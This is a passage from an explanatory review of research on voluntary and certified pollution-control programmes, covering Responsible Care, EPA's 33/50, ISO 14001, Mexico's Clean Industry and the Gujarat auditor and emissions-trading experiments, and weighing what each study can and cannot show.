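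Earlier membership of the association is a more doubtful instrument. In an earlier draft of the study, 89% of the observations of member plants came from firms that had belonged to the association before the programme, compared with 5% for non-member plants, so the instrument is almost the same as membership itself. If pollution was already following a different trend at the firms that joined the association in the 1980s, perhaps because they made products that are harder to clean up, that difference would bias the result. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger controlled for each plant's size, sub-industry and previous pollution, which reduces the problem. They also tested whether the instruments agree with one another and found that they do. But instruments that share the same bias would agree too, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger accept that no test can prove an instrument valid.

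The draft, which covered 2,735 plants, estimated that membership raised pollution per employee by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The published estimate for pollution intensity, a 15.1% increase, lies outside that interval, so the exact size of the increase deserves little weight. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution, and neither did King and Lenox, who used different methods.

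In the draft, the programme's effect was more favourable at plants that had polluted more the year before, as one would expect if members shared know-how and the dirtiest plants had the most to learn. But the estimated reduction in pollution was statistically significant for only about 1% of participating plants.

### Whether inspectors eased off

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger raise the possibility that members polluted more because regulators trusted them and inspected them less often, but they did not set out to test it. When they added inspections to their model as a check, they still found no reduction in pollution from membership.

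*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado 2013), a conference draft, reports an average of 0.63 clean-air inspections a year at member plants and 0.31 at others. These raw figures are the opposite of what we would expect if inspectors were more lenient with members. But member plants also released more than twice as much pollution on average, so inspectors had more reason to visit them. To find out whether membership led to leniency, researchers would need to compare inspections at the same plants before and after they joined, or at member and non-member plants with similar emissions.

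Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also mention that firms may treat membership as a substitute for cleaner plants, an explanation that doesn't depend on regulators acting differently.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The best evidence in the programme's favour concerns safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001, which had 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. In the raw data, members had 1.59 accidents per 100 plants a year and non-members had 1.12. But after correcting for selection, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 member plants a year, a reduction of 69%.

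Their instrument was the share of a firm's toxic releases made up of hazardous air pollutants, a legal category for which plants must install strict controls. A firm with a high share must install these controls whether or not it joins Responsible Care, so joining costs it less. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that the share has no direct effect on accidents, because equipment that burns off or absorbs vapours does not prevent falls or explosions, and because separate agencies regulate pollution and workplace safety. This is reasonable but not certain, since a company that rebuilds part of a plant to capture vapours may also replace old valves and alarms, which would make the plant safer without any help from Responsible Care.

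The result also calls for caution because it was significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. It implies that without the programme, member plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants a year, nearly four times the rate at non-members. That is a very large difference, even allowing for member plants being larger and more polluting. When the same researchers instead matched member plants with similar non-members, they estimated a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The two estimates are far apart, though the true reduction could be larger than 0.66 because matching can't adjust for hazards that the data don't record.

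Finger and Gamper-Rabindran offer a plausible explanation for why the programme might have reduced accidents without reducing pollution. Preventing accidents saves a firm money on insurance and legal claims, and much of the work is getting managers to pay attention. Responsible Care did this by requiring chief executives to sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings. Cutting toxic releases often requires expensive new equipment, and where the law doesn't limit a chemical, the firm may gain nothing by releasing less of it. On this account, a code without penalties can get firms to do things that already serve their own interests.

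The benefit may not have lasted. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the programme may have helped only its early members, or that the rest of the industry had caught up.

### The industry's figures and its defence

The Canadian association reported that its members cut total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999. Their releases of known carcinogens fell by 72%, and their releases of heavy metals to water fell by 74%. Output grew over the same years, so lower production can't explain the cuts.

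Moffet and colleagues are sympathetic to the programme but don't credit it with all of the cuts. Canadian law had set targets for some of the chemicals, including those that damage the ozone layer, and plants had to report to the national release register. The government's voluntary programme, ARET, also contributed. Moffet and colleagues found broad agreement among officials, environmental advocates and companies that Responsible Care had helped spread the cuts to all members, not just a few leaders. This claim is more modest than the 63%, and more believable because some of the people making it had no stake in the programme. It still rests on interviews, with no comparison group.

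The American association argued that the industry might avoid costly regulation by showing legislators that it could police itself, and that it could cut pollution at less cost to firms and society than a law would (Lenox reports the argument without endorsing it). Those savings matter only if the cuts happen. The American studies did not find that members cut more than non-members, so the argument holds only if the programme, or the fear of a law that led to it, improved the whole industry, which remains possible.

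Defenders can also fairly object that toxic releases were never the main point. The industry created the American programme after Bhopal, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concede that managers may have put process safety ahead of reducing pollution. The accident results give this objection some support. But one of the six codes covered pollution prevention, and the association advertised it to the public.

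The clearest benefit to the companies themselves was the share-price gain that Barnett and King found. Non-members benefited too, and the gain may have come more from public outreach than from cleaner plants.

### Outside certification

By 2002 the programme was losing support. Vidovic and colleagues, in a conference draft, cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities by then, up from 13% in 1988, so members were increasingly promising what the law already required of every firm. In 2002 the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. Members had to obtain it between 2005 and the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

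King and Lenox had hoped that this change might separate clean firms from dirty ones and allow the association to penalise the dirty ones. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) tested it using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. The study compared the change in emissions at member plants after certification began with the change at plants outside the programme, using instrumental variables to deal with selection. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years and also found no significant effect.

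The accident result is the weaker of the two because serious accidents are rare. If 500 member plants had 1.5 accidents per 100 plants a year, they would have about 37 accidents over five years. If certification prevented a fifth of them, there would be seven or eight fewer, but the total could easily vary by that much by chance. A study could therefore miss a useful improvement in safety. A large effect on emissions should have been easier to detect, because every plant in the data reports its emissions every year.

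The design of the audits may explain why they changed so little. An auditor checked that a company had a management system and could show progress towards its goals, but the company chose the goals, so a plant with modest targets and good paperwork could pass. Auditors may also have reasons to be lenient with the firms they audit, a possibility researchers have since tested in field experiments. By 2005 the law required much of what the code did, so certifying that members followed the code may have added little to what regulators already enforced.

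### Informed outsiders

King and Lenox suggested that self-regulation needs penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They wanted outsiders because a firm's competitors may go easy on it or use a penalty to hurt it. The outsiders had to be informed because they could not hold a firm to account unless they could investigate it individually.

King and Lenox's model was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a member to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down. King and Lenox cautioned that the nuclear industry had fewer firms and less competition than the chemical industry, so its success may not transfer. They thought that independent certifiers, and journalists and campaign groups that publish firms' results,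 might also hold firms to account.

Outside auditors carried out Responsible Care's later audits, but they looked mainly at management systems, and a bad emissions record was not in itself a reason to fail. The disappointing results are therefore evidence against audits of that kind, but they don't show what would happen if an outsider measured each plant's pollution and could penalise the firm for it.

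Becoming informed is also hard, even where the data are public. To rank chemical firms, King and Lenox had to match the TRI with a commercial database of employers, write a program to correct identification numbers that plants had entered wrongly, and weight 246 chemicals by toxicity. Few neighbours or journalists could have done the same. The chemical industry was also one of the most closely measured, in a country with unusually detailed reporting laws. King and Lenox wrote that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

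## Voluntary programmes run with governments or certifiers

Responsible Care's members wrote their own code, and each chose its own targets. A government agency might set a harder goal than an industry would choose, and it can inspect plants and publish what they release. An outside certifier can refuse a certificate to a plant that falls short. If lenient terms explain Responsible Care's poor results, programmes run by outsiders should do better. Economists have tested this repeatedly on 33/50, EPA's first voluntary programme.

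### What EPA asked for

EPA started 33/50 in February 1991. It picked 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, toluene, lead and mercury, and set a national goal of cutting releases from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. (Releases here include waste that plants sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal.) EPA then wrote to the chief executives of thousands of companies, beginning with the 600 or so that released the most.

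EPA's goal was for the country as a whole and did not bind any company. A company that joined could set its own target or none, and could drop out without penalty, so it was about as free as a member of Responsible Care. In return for joining, it got a certificate and was named in EPA's reports. Officially, it did not get gentler treatment from inspectors. Innes and Sam (2008) quote an EPA document that called participation "enforcement neutral".

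EPA (1999) reports that industry reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. The 1,294 companies that joined were 13% of those eligible, but they accounted for more than 60% of releases in 1988. By 1995 they had cut their releases by 64%, compared with 40% for companies outside the programme.

Individual pledges were less reliable than these totals suggest. EPA could measure the pledges of 779 companies against their 1988 releases, and 186 of those companies missed their targets. Together, those 186 released slightly more in 1995 than in 1990. The 779 companies still cut 507 million pounds in total, against the 370 million pledged, because the others cut much more than they had promised.

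### Cuts made before 1991

EPA measured progress from 1988, three years before the programme began, so companies could count cuts they had already made. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected to this early on. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that about 40% of the reductions reported up to 1992 came before the launch and about 26% came from companies outside the programme (the two shares may overlap). According to EPA's final figures, the companies that pledged to cut 370 million pounds from their 1988 releases had already cut 164 million pounds (44% of the pledge) by 1990.

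Participants were also cutting pollution faster than other companies before the programme began. The annual rates below are calculated from EPA's totals.

| | Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | 1990 | 1995 | Average annual cut, 1988–90 | Average annual cut, 1990–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 935 | 743 | 338 | 10.8% | 14.6% |
| **Non-participants** | 562 | 522 | 335 | 3.6% | 8.5% |

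After 1990, participants' annual rate of reduction rose by about 4 percentage points and non-participants' by about 5, so this crude difference-in-differences shows no benefit from joining. The comparison is worse for the programme when measured in pounds, because participants' average annual cut shrank from 96 million to 81 million while non-participants' grew from 20 million to 37 million.

Two years is a short period for judging a trend, and by 1991 participants may have had only expensive cuts left to make. The Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 may also have sped up cuts by non-participants, because it required every plant on the TRI to report what it was doing to produce less waste, whether or not its owner had joined 33/50. Still, the table shows that the gap between 64% and 40% is a poor measure of the programme's effect.

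### Chemicals already on the way out

Some of the 17 chemicals would have declined without any programme. The United States was phasing out the ozone-depleting ones under the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, and releases of one of them, the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, fell by 88% between 1988 and 1995. Excluding the ozone-depleting chemicals reduces the overall decline only slightly, from 55% to 50%, according to EPA.

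In 1990 Congress listed 189 hazardous air pollutants for EPA to regulate, including the chemicals targeted by the voluntary 33/50 programme. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that firms expecting those controls had a reason to start early. This complicates EPA's best argument for the programme, that the targeted chemicals fell by 47% between 1990 and 1995 while other chemicals on the TRI fell by 25%. In the year after the programme ended, the targeted chemicals fell by another 11% and the others hardly at all. EPA presents this as a lasting benefit, but it would also be expected if companies were preparing for a law that had not yet taken full effect.

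EPA's measure also left out waste that plants sent away to be recycled or burned for energy, so a plant could improve its figure without producing less waste. EPA wanted companies to prevent pollution at its source, but GAO noted that it did not require them to report how they had made their cuts, because it feared this would discourage them from joining.

### Why the studies disagree

In the first major statistical study, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) found that participation significantly reduced releases of the targeted chemicals. They studied firms in the American chemical industry, using data that ran from 1989 to 1993 by Bi and Khanna's account. To correct for selection, they estimated how likely each firm was to join and used that estimate when comparing releases. They also found that firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid future liabilities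 and compliance costs.

Later work weakened this result. In 2007 Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (a different Khanna) studied a wider range of industries between 1991 and 1995. According to Bi and Khanna, the 2007 study argued that the effect disappeared after accounting for cuts firms had made before the programme and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and separately examined each industry and releases to air, water and land. She found significant reductions in some cases but not in others.

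These studies all have trouble identifying which plants took part. EPA counted a company as a participant even if only one of its plants had joined. Bi and Khanna identified 1,268 participating companies with 5,852 plants, but only 1,033 of those plants had made their own commitment. Suppose a company has ten plants with equal releases, and the programme leads one to halve its releases while the others stay the same. The company's total releases fall by 5%, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations. Gamper-Rabindran lacked records for individual plants and had to assume that every plant of a participating company took part.

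Two teams later obtained those records and reached conflicting conclusions. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied 2,034 plants belonging to 197 publicly owned companies that had joined. They compared the 126 plants that had made their own commitment with the 1,908 that had not, and found no significant effect on releases. Bi and Khanna also included plants of companies that had not joined, and found a large effect.

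Vidovic and Khanna had a good reason to compare plants only within participating companies. They wanted to know what plants do without a reward, and a plant gained little extra by committing because the whole company shared the good publicity. But their test is narrow. If a chief executive signed up and then told every plant to cut back, the programme would have changed the comparison plants too, and the study would not detect that effect. With only 126 committed plants, a moderate effect could also go undetected. Their sample was unusual too. Among its publicly owned companies, participants cut releases by 42.4% between 1991 and 1995 and non-participants by 43.6%. In EPA's full data, which included thousands of private companies, the figures were 41.8% and 30.4%. Vidovic and Khanna recognised this and also analysed a larger sample.

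Bi and Khanna's estimate has the opposite weakness of being almost too large to believe. They estimated that the annual rate of reduction was 35% higher at participating plants, on a logarithmic scale, which means that releases ended each year about 30% lower than they otherwise would have. After five years, a participating plant would be releasing about a sixth as much as a similar plant outside the programme. The actual gap in pounds was much smaller. Vidovic and Khanna report that, within participating companies, plants with their own commitment cut releases by 52.3% over the programme and other plants by 39.5%. Bi and Khanna's estimate gives small plants as much weight as large ones, which may account for some of the difference. When they treated every plant of a participating company as a participant, their figure fell from 35% to 6%. These numbers come from a conference draft, but the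 version published in 2012, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, also reports faster cuts by participants and a weaker effect with company-level data.

To correct for selection, both teams used the order in which EPA sent its invitations as an instrument. That order was not random, unlike the letters Bennear and Coglianese imagined, because EPA wrote first to the biggest polluters, who probably also faced the most outside pressure. Vidovic and Khanna also used each plant's cuts between 1988 and 1990 as an instrument. Bi and Khanna tested that instrument on their own data and rejected it because early cuts seemed to be directly connected with later ones. The choice of instrument may matter a good deal for the answer, and neither team has one that comes close to random assignment.

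On the two disputed points, Bi and Khanna found that the effect extended to the 15 chemicals that were not being phased out, and that controlling for earlier cuts did not change their conclusion. They also found that only plants that joined in the first year did better than non-participants. Those plants may have taken the programme most seriously, or their releases may already have been falling. Some plants probably did cut more because of 33/50, but it is unclear how many, and most of the 55% fall would very likely have happened without it.

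### Certificates in the United States and Mexico

Unlike 33/50, ISO 14001 requires an outside auditor to approve a plant before it can claim membership. The auditor checks the plant's management system, not its emissions. Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied nearly 3,700 American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act and concluded that joining improved plants' compliance with the law, after allowing for past compliance and selection. Their companion paper, *Covenants with weak swords*, analysed more than 3,000 plants and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than the others. The title refers to the standard's weak monitoring and penalties, which, according to the theory of adverse selection, should have let bad performers in.

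This result is more encouraging than any in the emissions studies of Responsible Care. The difference is odd because Responsible Care also brought in similar outside certification, and researchers found no significant effect. One possible explanation is that the chemical association required all its members to be certified, while plants chose ISO 14001 for themselves. Managers who want a system may well use it better than those who are required to have one. But such managers might also have improved their plants without certification. Other studies of ISO 14001 have had uneven results. The compliance finding also depends on having a law to comply with and inspectors who notice violations.

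Those conditions are weaker in many developing countries. *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* (Blackman, 2011) describes proponents' argument that private certification might get round the failings of public regulators there. *What Drives Voluntary Eco-Certification in Mexico?* (Blackman and Guerrero, 2012) used data on some 59,000 facilities and found that fines from regulators made plants more likely to seek ISO 14001 certification, so even this private scheme relied on the government for some of its participants.

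Mexico's government also ran its own programme, Clean Industry, which offered a stronger incentive than 33/50 because a plant with a certificate could in effect delay inspections and possible fines. In *Voluntary environmental regulation in developing countries*, Blackman, Lahiri and colleagues (2010) used records on more than 100,000 facilities and found that the programme attracted dirty plants under pressure from regulators, rather than clean ones looking for credit. These plants had the most room to improve, yet participants were not fined at a substantially lower rate than non-participants. The researchers conclude that the programme had no large, lasting effect on participants' environmental performance.

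Fines are an imperfect measure of pollution, because a regulator can only fine a plant for violations it discovers. But if inspectors visited certified plants less often, those plants should have received fewer fines, which would have made the programme look better than it was. The Mexican evidence suggests that government pressure can get the right plants to sign up without making them change for long.

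### Europe and the pooled studies

European governments have usually negotiated targets with industry, often under the threat of stricter rules. If the theory of bargaining under a threat is right, this should work better than simply asking firms to volunteer. But the results are harder to interpret. EPA set the 33/50 goals itself, whereas a negotiated target depends partly on what firms already expect to achieve, so meeting it may be weak evidence that the programme worked. In Britain's Climate Change Agreements, energy-intensive industries paid a reduced rate of energy tax if they met agreed targets. Firms that missed their targets therefore stood to lose money, unlike firms that broke their commitments to EPA.

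*Reality Check* (Morgenstern and Pizer, 2007) examines the British scheme and six other programmes from the United States, Europe and Japan, including 33/50 and the Japanese business federation's voluntary plan on climate change. The book relies on specialists' case studies of each programme rather than pooled statistics. Most programmes had positive results, but Morgenstern and Pizer found that the gains were small compared with the changes that would have happened anyway and with the effects of factors such as higher energy prices. They also warn that a programme's gains may run out quickly, once firms have made the cheap and easy improvements. In a later commentary, *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, they conclude that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programmes.

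Seven cases are too few to show that one region does better than another. *Reality Check* also covers only programmes with enough information for a case study, and these may not be typical. It still suggests that modest results were not unique to American programmes.

The pooled analysis by Darnall and Sides is less favourable still. The nine studies they combined covered more than 30,000 firms, and according to Environmental Protection, companies that stayed out of voluntary programmes did better than those that joined. EPA was then spending $69 million a year on such programmes, or 1.6% of its budget. Pooling makes an estimate more precise but does not remove selection bias. If dirtier firms with less scope for quick improvement tend to join, and the original studies did not correct for that, the pooled estimate has the same bias. Pooling also averages over programmes with very different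 terms, whereas the 2024 analysis of 103 studies allows comparisons between programmes.

*Reality Check* and the pooled study disagree about whether the average effect is slightly positive or slightly negative. Neither suggests that it is large.

Better rewards from government don't seem to have solved the problem. EPA had promised neutrality under 33/50, but its later programme, Performance Track, offered explicit regulatory benefits to plants with good environmental records. Coglianese and Nash studied Performance Track, and in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (The Regulatory Review, 2014) they warn that programmes of this kind have severe limits and often achieve less than advertised. EPA was still running dozens of voluntary programmes when they wrote.

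### When plants keep a promise to audit themselves

Some firms keep their word and others don't, a difference that averages hide. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what separates them. The EPA had a policy of waiving or reducing penalties for companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and corrected them. A plant that used the policy was in effect promising to police itself, though the promise could be sincere or just a way to look cooperative. Short and Toffel followed American plants regulated under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whose compliance improved after using the policy.

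Plants followed through more because regulators were watching them than because regulators were threatening them, according to Ruvinsky's summary of the research in *Virtue or Else*. Short suggests that activists can do some of the watching too. This supports one half of Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, that self-policing works when an inspector is likely to notice its absence. It fits less well with the idea that a bigger threat always produces more sincere effort, because managers who volunteer under threat may only want the threat to go away.

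Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. This is evidence against the hope that self-regulation will reform the worst performers, and it matches the results of Clean Industry. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is a useful addition to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it. Inspectors choose which plants to watch, so those choices may explain some of the link between surveillance and good behaviour. Even so, the finding on poor compliers does not suggest that plants would have done as well if officials had left them alone.

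### What regulation achieved over the same years

A small effect might still be worth having if laws did no better. For comparison, Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, examine why air pollution from American factories fell by 60% between 1990 and 2008, although output rose substantially. Factories may have switched to making cleaner products, perhaps as dirty production moved abroad, or they may have made the same products more cleanly.

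To separate these, Shapiro and Walker used production data for nearly every manufactured product. As a hypothetical example, if output rose by 30% and the mix of products stayed the same, pollution would rise from 100 to 130 unless factories changed their methods. If pollution instead fell to 40, pollution per unit of output would have dropped by 69%. Shapiro and Walker found that lower pollution per unit of output within product categories accounted for most of the real decline. They then built a model of how firms respond to regulation, productivity and trade. In the model, the cost that regulation places on polluting, expressed as a tax, doubled between 1990 and 2008, and this explains most of the fall in emissions.

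Shapiro and Walker infer this tax from firms' behaviour, not from actual charges, so their model could attribute to regulation the effects of other pressures to pollute less, such as fear of bad publicity. They also studied air pollution in general, and many of the toxic releases in the 33/50 studies were not yet regulated in the same way. Even so, their results make it hard to argue that voluntary action was a main cause of the decline.

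Individual laws can also achieve less than expected. *A Retrospective Study of EPA's Air Toxics Program* examines five of the costliest rules that EPA issued under the 1990 law on hazardous air pollutants. Printing and publishing plants and paper mills made important cuts in emissions between the publication of their rules and the compliance deadline, but the paper mills' cuts were smaller than EPA had expected.

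Management-based regulation falls between a voluntary programme and an emissions limit. It requires a plant to study its processes and write a plan for reducing risk, but lets the plant choose its own goals. Responsible Care had similar expectations of its members, but management-based regulation is compulsory for every plant it covers. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in the 14 states that had adopted such laws for toxic chemicals with plants in other states. She found that releases fell more at the plants the laws covered. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which used differences in when states adopted pollution prevention programmes, also found strong evidence that such measures can affect releases. It found that the federal act of 1990 affected releases too.

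Requiring managers to plan may lead them to find savings they had overlooked, and when the law covers every plant, those with the most to find can't opt out. That would explain why similar paperwork had a larger effect as a legal duty than as a condition of membership. But states that passed these laws may also have done more to protect the environment in other ways, so selection could still bias comparisons between states.

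We can't tell from these studies whether the target, the auditor, the reward or the inspector matters most. 33/50 had a public target but no auditor, ISO 14001 has auditors but no emissions target, and Clean Industry combined a certificate with relief from inspections in Mexico, where enforcement was weaker. Some researchers measured pounds of toxic chemicals, while others measured compliance with air pollution law or fines. The difference between finding no effect in Mexico and a positive effect in the United States may therefore come from the programme, the country or the measure.

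Comparisons between participants and non-participants also do not show how a programme affects later laws. Congress had already ordered controls on hazardous air pollutants before 33/50 began, so the programme did not prevent them. Its early success may have made officials slower or more lenient in writing the rules, or it may have given them proof that deep cuts were affordable. Finding out would require a history of the rule-making.

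## Field experiments and independent measurement of self-reported pollution

Most of the American studies described so far rely on plants' own reports to the TRI, so some of the cuts they found may not be real. Checking them requires independent measurements of the same pollution. Few researchers have managed to get these, but those who have usually found more pollution, or more violations, than the official record showed.

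The most thorough attempt took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Four economists worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how plants got their pollution audits and then checked the auditors' figures themselves.

### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to both the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to renew their certificates every two years and limited each team to 15 plants a year. No firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the board can strike off an auditor who files false reports.

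But plants chose their own auditors and paid them directly. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). At that price, many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements. An auditor who did the work properly would have had to charge more for a report that the plant liked less. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then sued to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them, and lost.

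The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories that discharge a lot of wastewater. In 2009 a lottery assigned 233 plants to a reformed audit system for two years, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the reform, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

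Late in the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of the plants that still hired their own auditors. The auditors did not know this would happen, and the researchers did not pass the results to the regulator.

### What auditors reported and what plants emitted

The legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants hired their own auditors, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and 7% were above it. When the colleges measured the same chimneys, only 19% of readings were in that range, and 59% were above the limit.

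The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the colleges' readings didn't. Bunching alone doesn't prove fraud, because a plant trying to save money might clean up only as much as the law requires, but then the colleges would have found the same pattern. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported, which suggests that many auditors wrote down a plausible number without measuring.

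Auditors understated levels of the other pollutants too. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limit across all pollutants, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | Auditors' reports | Colleges' measurements |
|---|---|---|
| **Plants that hired their own auditor** | 85% | 56% |
| **Plants in the reformed system** | 67% | 62% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to 5. Some auditors still misreported their readings. Under the reform, 39% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

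Attracting more honest auditors probably does not explain why the reform worked. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm tended to report higher pollution at plants that had not hired it.

The researchers then surveyed pollution at both groups of plants about six months after the last audits. Plants in the reformed system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a measure of how widely readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The estimated fall in air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance.

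One of the water measures is biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen that microbes use as they break down waste. The limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but plants whose wastewater received no further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 61 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit, but would still leave the average plant far above it. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit hardly rose even though pollution fell.

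The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, which fits how the regulator punished violations. When its inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

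The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that reporting improved. The estimated reduction in pollution depends partly on extreme readings at a few plants outside the reform, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if we cap those readings. Duflo and colleagues think the readings were genuine, because the same plants had violated the limits before and had other high readings in the survey.

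### Which part of the reform mattered

The lottery assigned the whole package at once, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some of them would work alone.

For example, suppose a plant offers its auditor $300 for a false report. If the colleges re-check one report in five, and an auditor caught lying loses future work worth more than $1,500, the expected loss exceeds the bribe and honesty pays. Without re-checks, lying pays however much future work is at stake, and a higher fee only raises the auditor's income. If the plant also chooses the auditor, an honest auditor loses the plant's business as well. If that business is worth $400, the penalty for lying would have to exceed $3,500 for honesty to pay.

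The timing of the accuracy bonus gives some evidence about its effect apart from the other reforms. During the first year, reported pollution at plants in the reformed system gradually fell, as one would expect if the plants were cleaning up. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, then started falling again. Auditors probably became more accurate because they were paid for accuracy, but something else could have changed at the same time.

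Re-checking may also have had an effect of its own. Auditors who had recently had a reading checked at a plant outside the reform became more accurate at such plants, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too. The experiment provides no similar evidence for random assignment or the central fund, so the case for them rests on the economic argument that a plant able to choose its auditor will look for a lenient one.

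### More inspections, and a market for permits

At the same time, the researchers tested whether the regulator could reduce pollution by inspecting more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes how the regulator doubled its inspection rate at a random group of plants. An earlier draft reports that these plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. Yet they complied only slightly more often.

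Duflo and colleagues suggest that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it thought dirtiest up to ten times. Using a model of these choices, rather than the lottery, the researchers estimated that inspections the regulator targeted itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. They also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, so better measurement could have improved its targeting.

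The next experiment in Gujarat replaced occasional visits with continuous measurement. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) covers 318 large coal-burning plants around Surat. All of them had to install monitors that recorded the total weight of particulates leaving their chimneys. A lottery put 162 plants into an emissions market, while the other 156 stayed under the old limits on particulate concentration. The regulator capped the market plants' total emissions, gave away 80% of the permits and auctioned the rest. Plants could trade permits, and the regulator fined any plant that ended a period of four to six weeks with too few to cover its emissions.

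Between September 2019 and April 2021, plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than plants outside it. Since both groups had monitors, the monitors alone can't explain the difference. The regulator set a stricter cap than it had intended because its initial emissions data were incomplete. It then tightened the cap when permits turned out to be cheap, so part of the reduction came from stricter limits rather than trading. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market made any given level of emissions 11% cheaper to achieve.

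Plants in the market held enough permits 99% of the time. The researchers compare this with 66% compliance with the old limits before the experiment, but the two figures measure different things, because a dirty plant could comply with the market's rules by buying permits, which the old system didn't allow. The more important evidence that enforcement worked is that the regulator fined a couple of plants after the first period, and nearly all plants held enough permits from then on.

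Plants could still benefit when their monitors failed. Readings often went missing, and the factories blamed their internet connections. The regulator then began to count each missing reading as a high one. "Suddenly, everyone's monitors started working," Greenstone told Think Global Health. Suppose a plant emits 100 kilograms a day and its monitor is off for five days in 30. If missing days count as zero, the plant has to cover only 2,500 of the 3,000 kilograms it emitted. If each missing day counts as 200 kilograms, it has to cover 3,500. The US Acid Rain Program, an emissions market for power stations, also fills gaps with high values. Zou, an economist who studies monitoring, said on the podcast Resources Radio that very little of the program's data is missing.

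The Surat results may not transfer easily to other places. Mongabay India's *Trading emissions to help cut air pollution more effectively* (2025) reports doubts about whether pollution boards in other states have the capacity to run such a market. Greenstone and colleagues had spent about a decade working with Gujarat's regulator on the monitoring standards, the rules and the trading platform. Three of the four economists behind the Surat study also ran the audit and inspection experiments, so a trial elsewhere by a different team would add valuable evidence.

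### Norwegian importers that audited themselves

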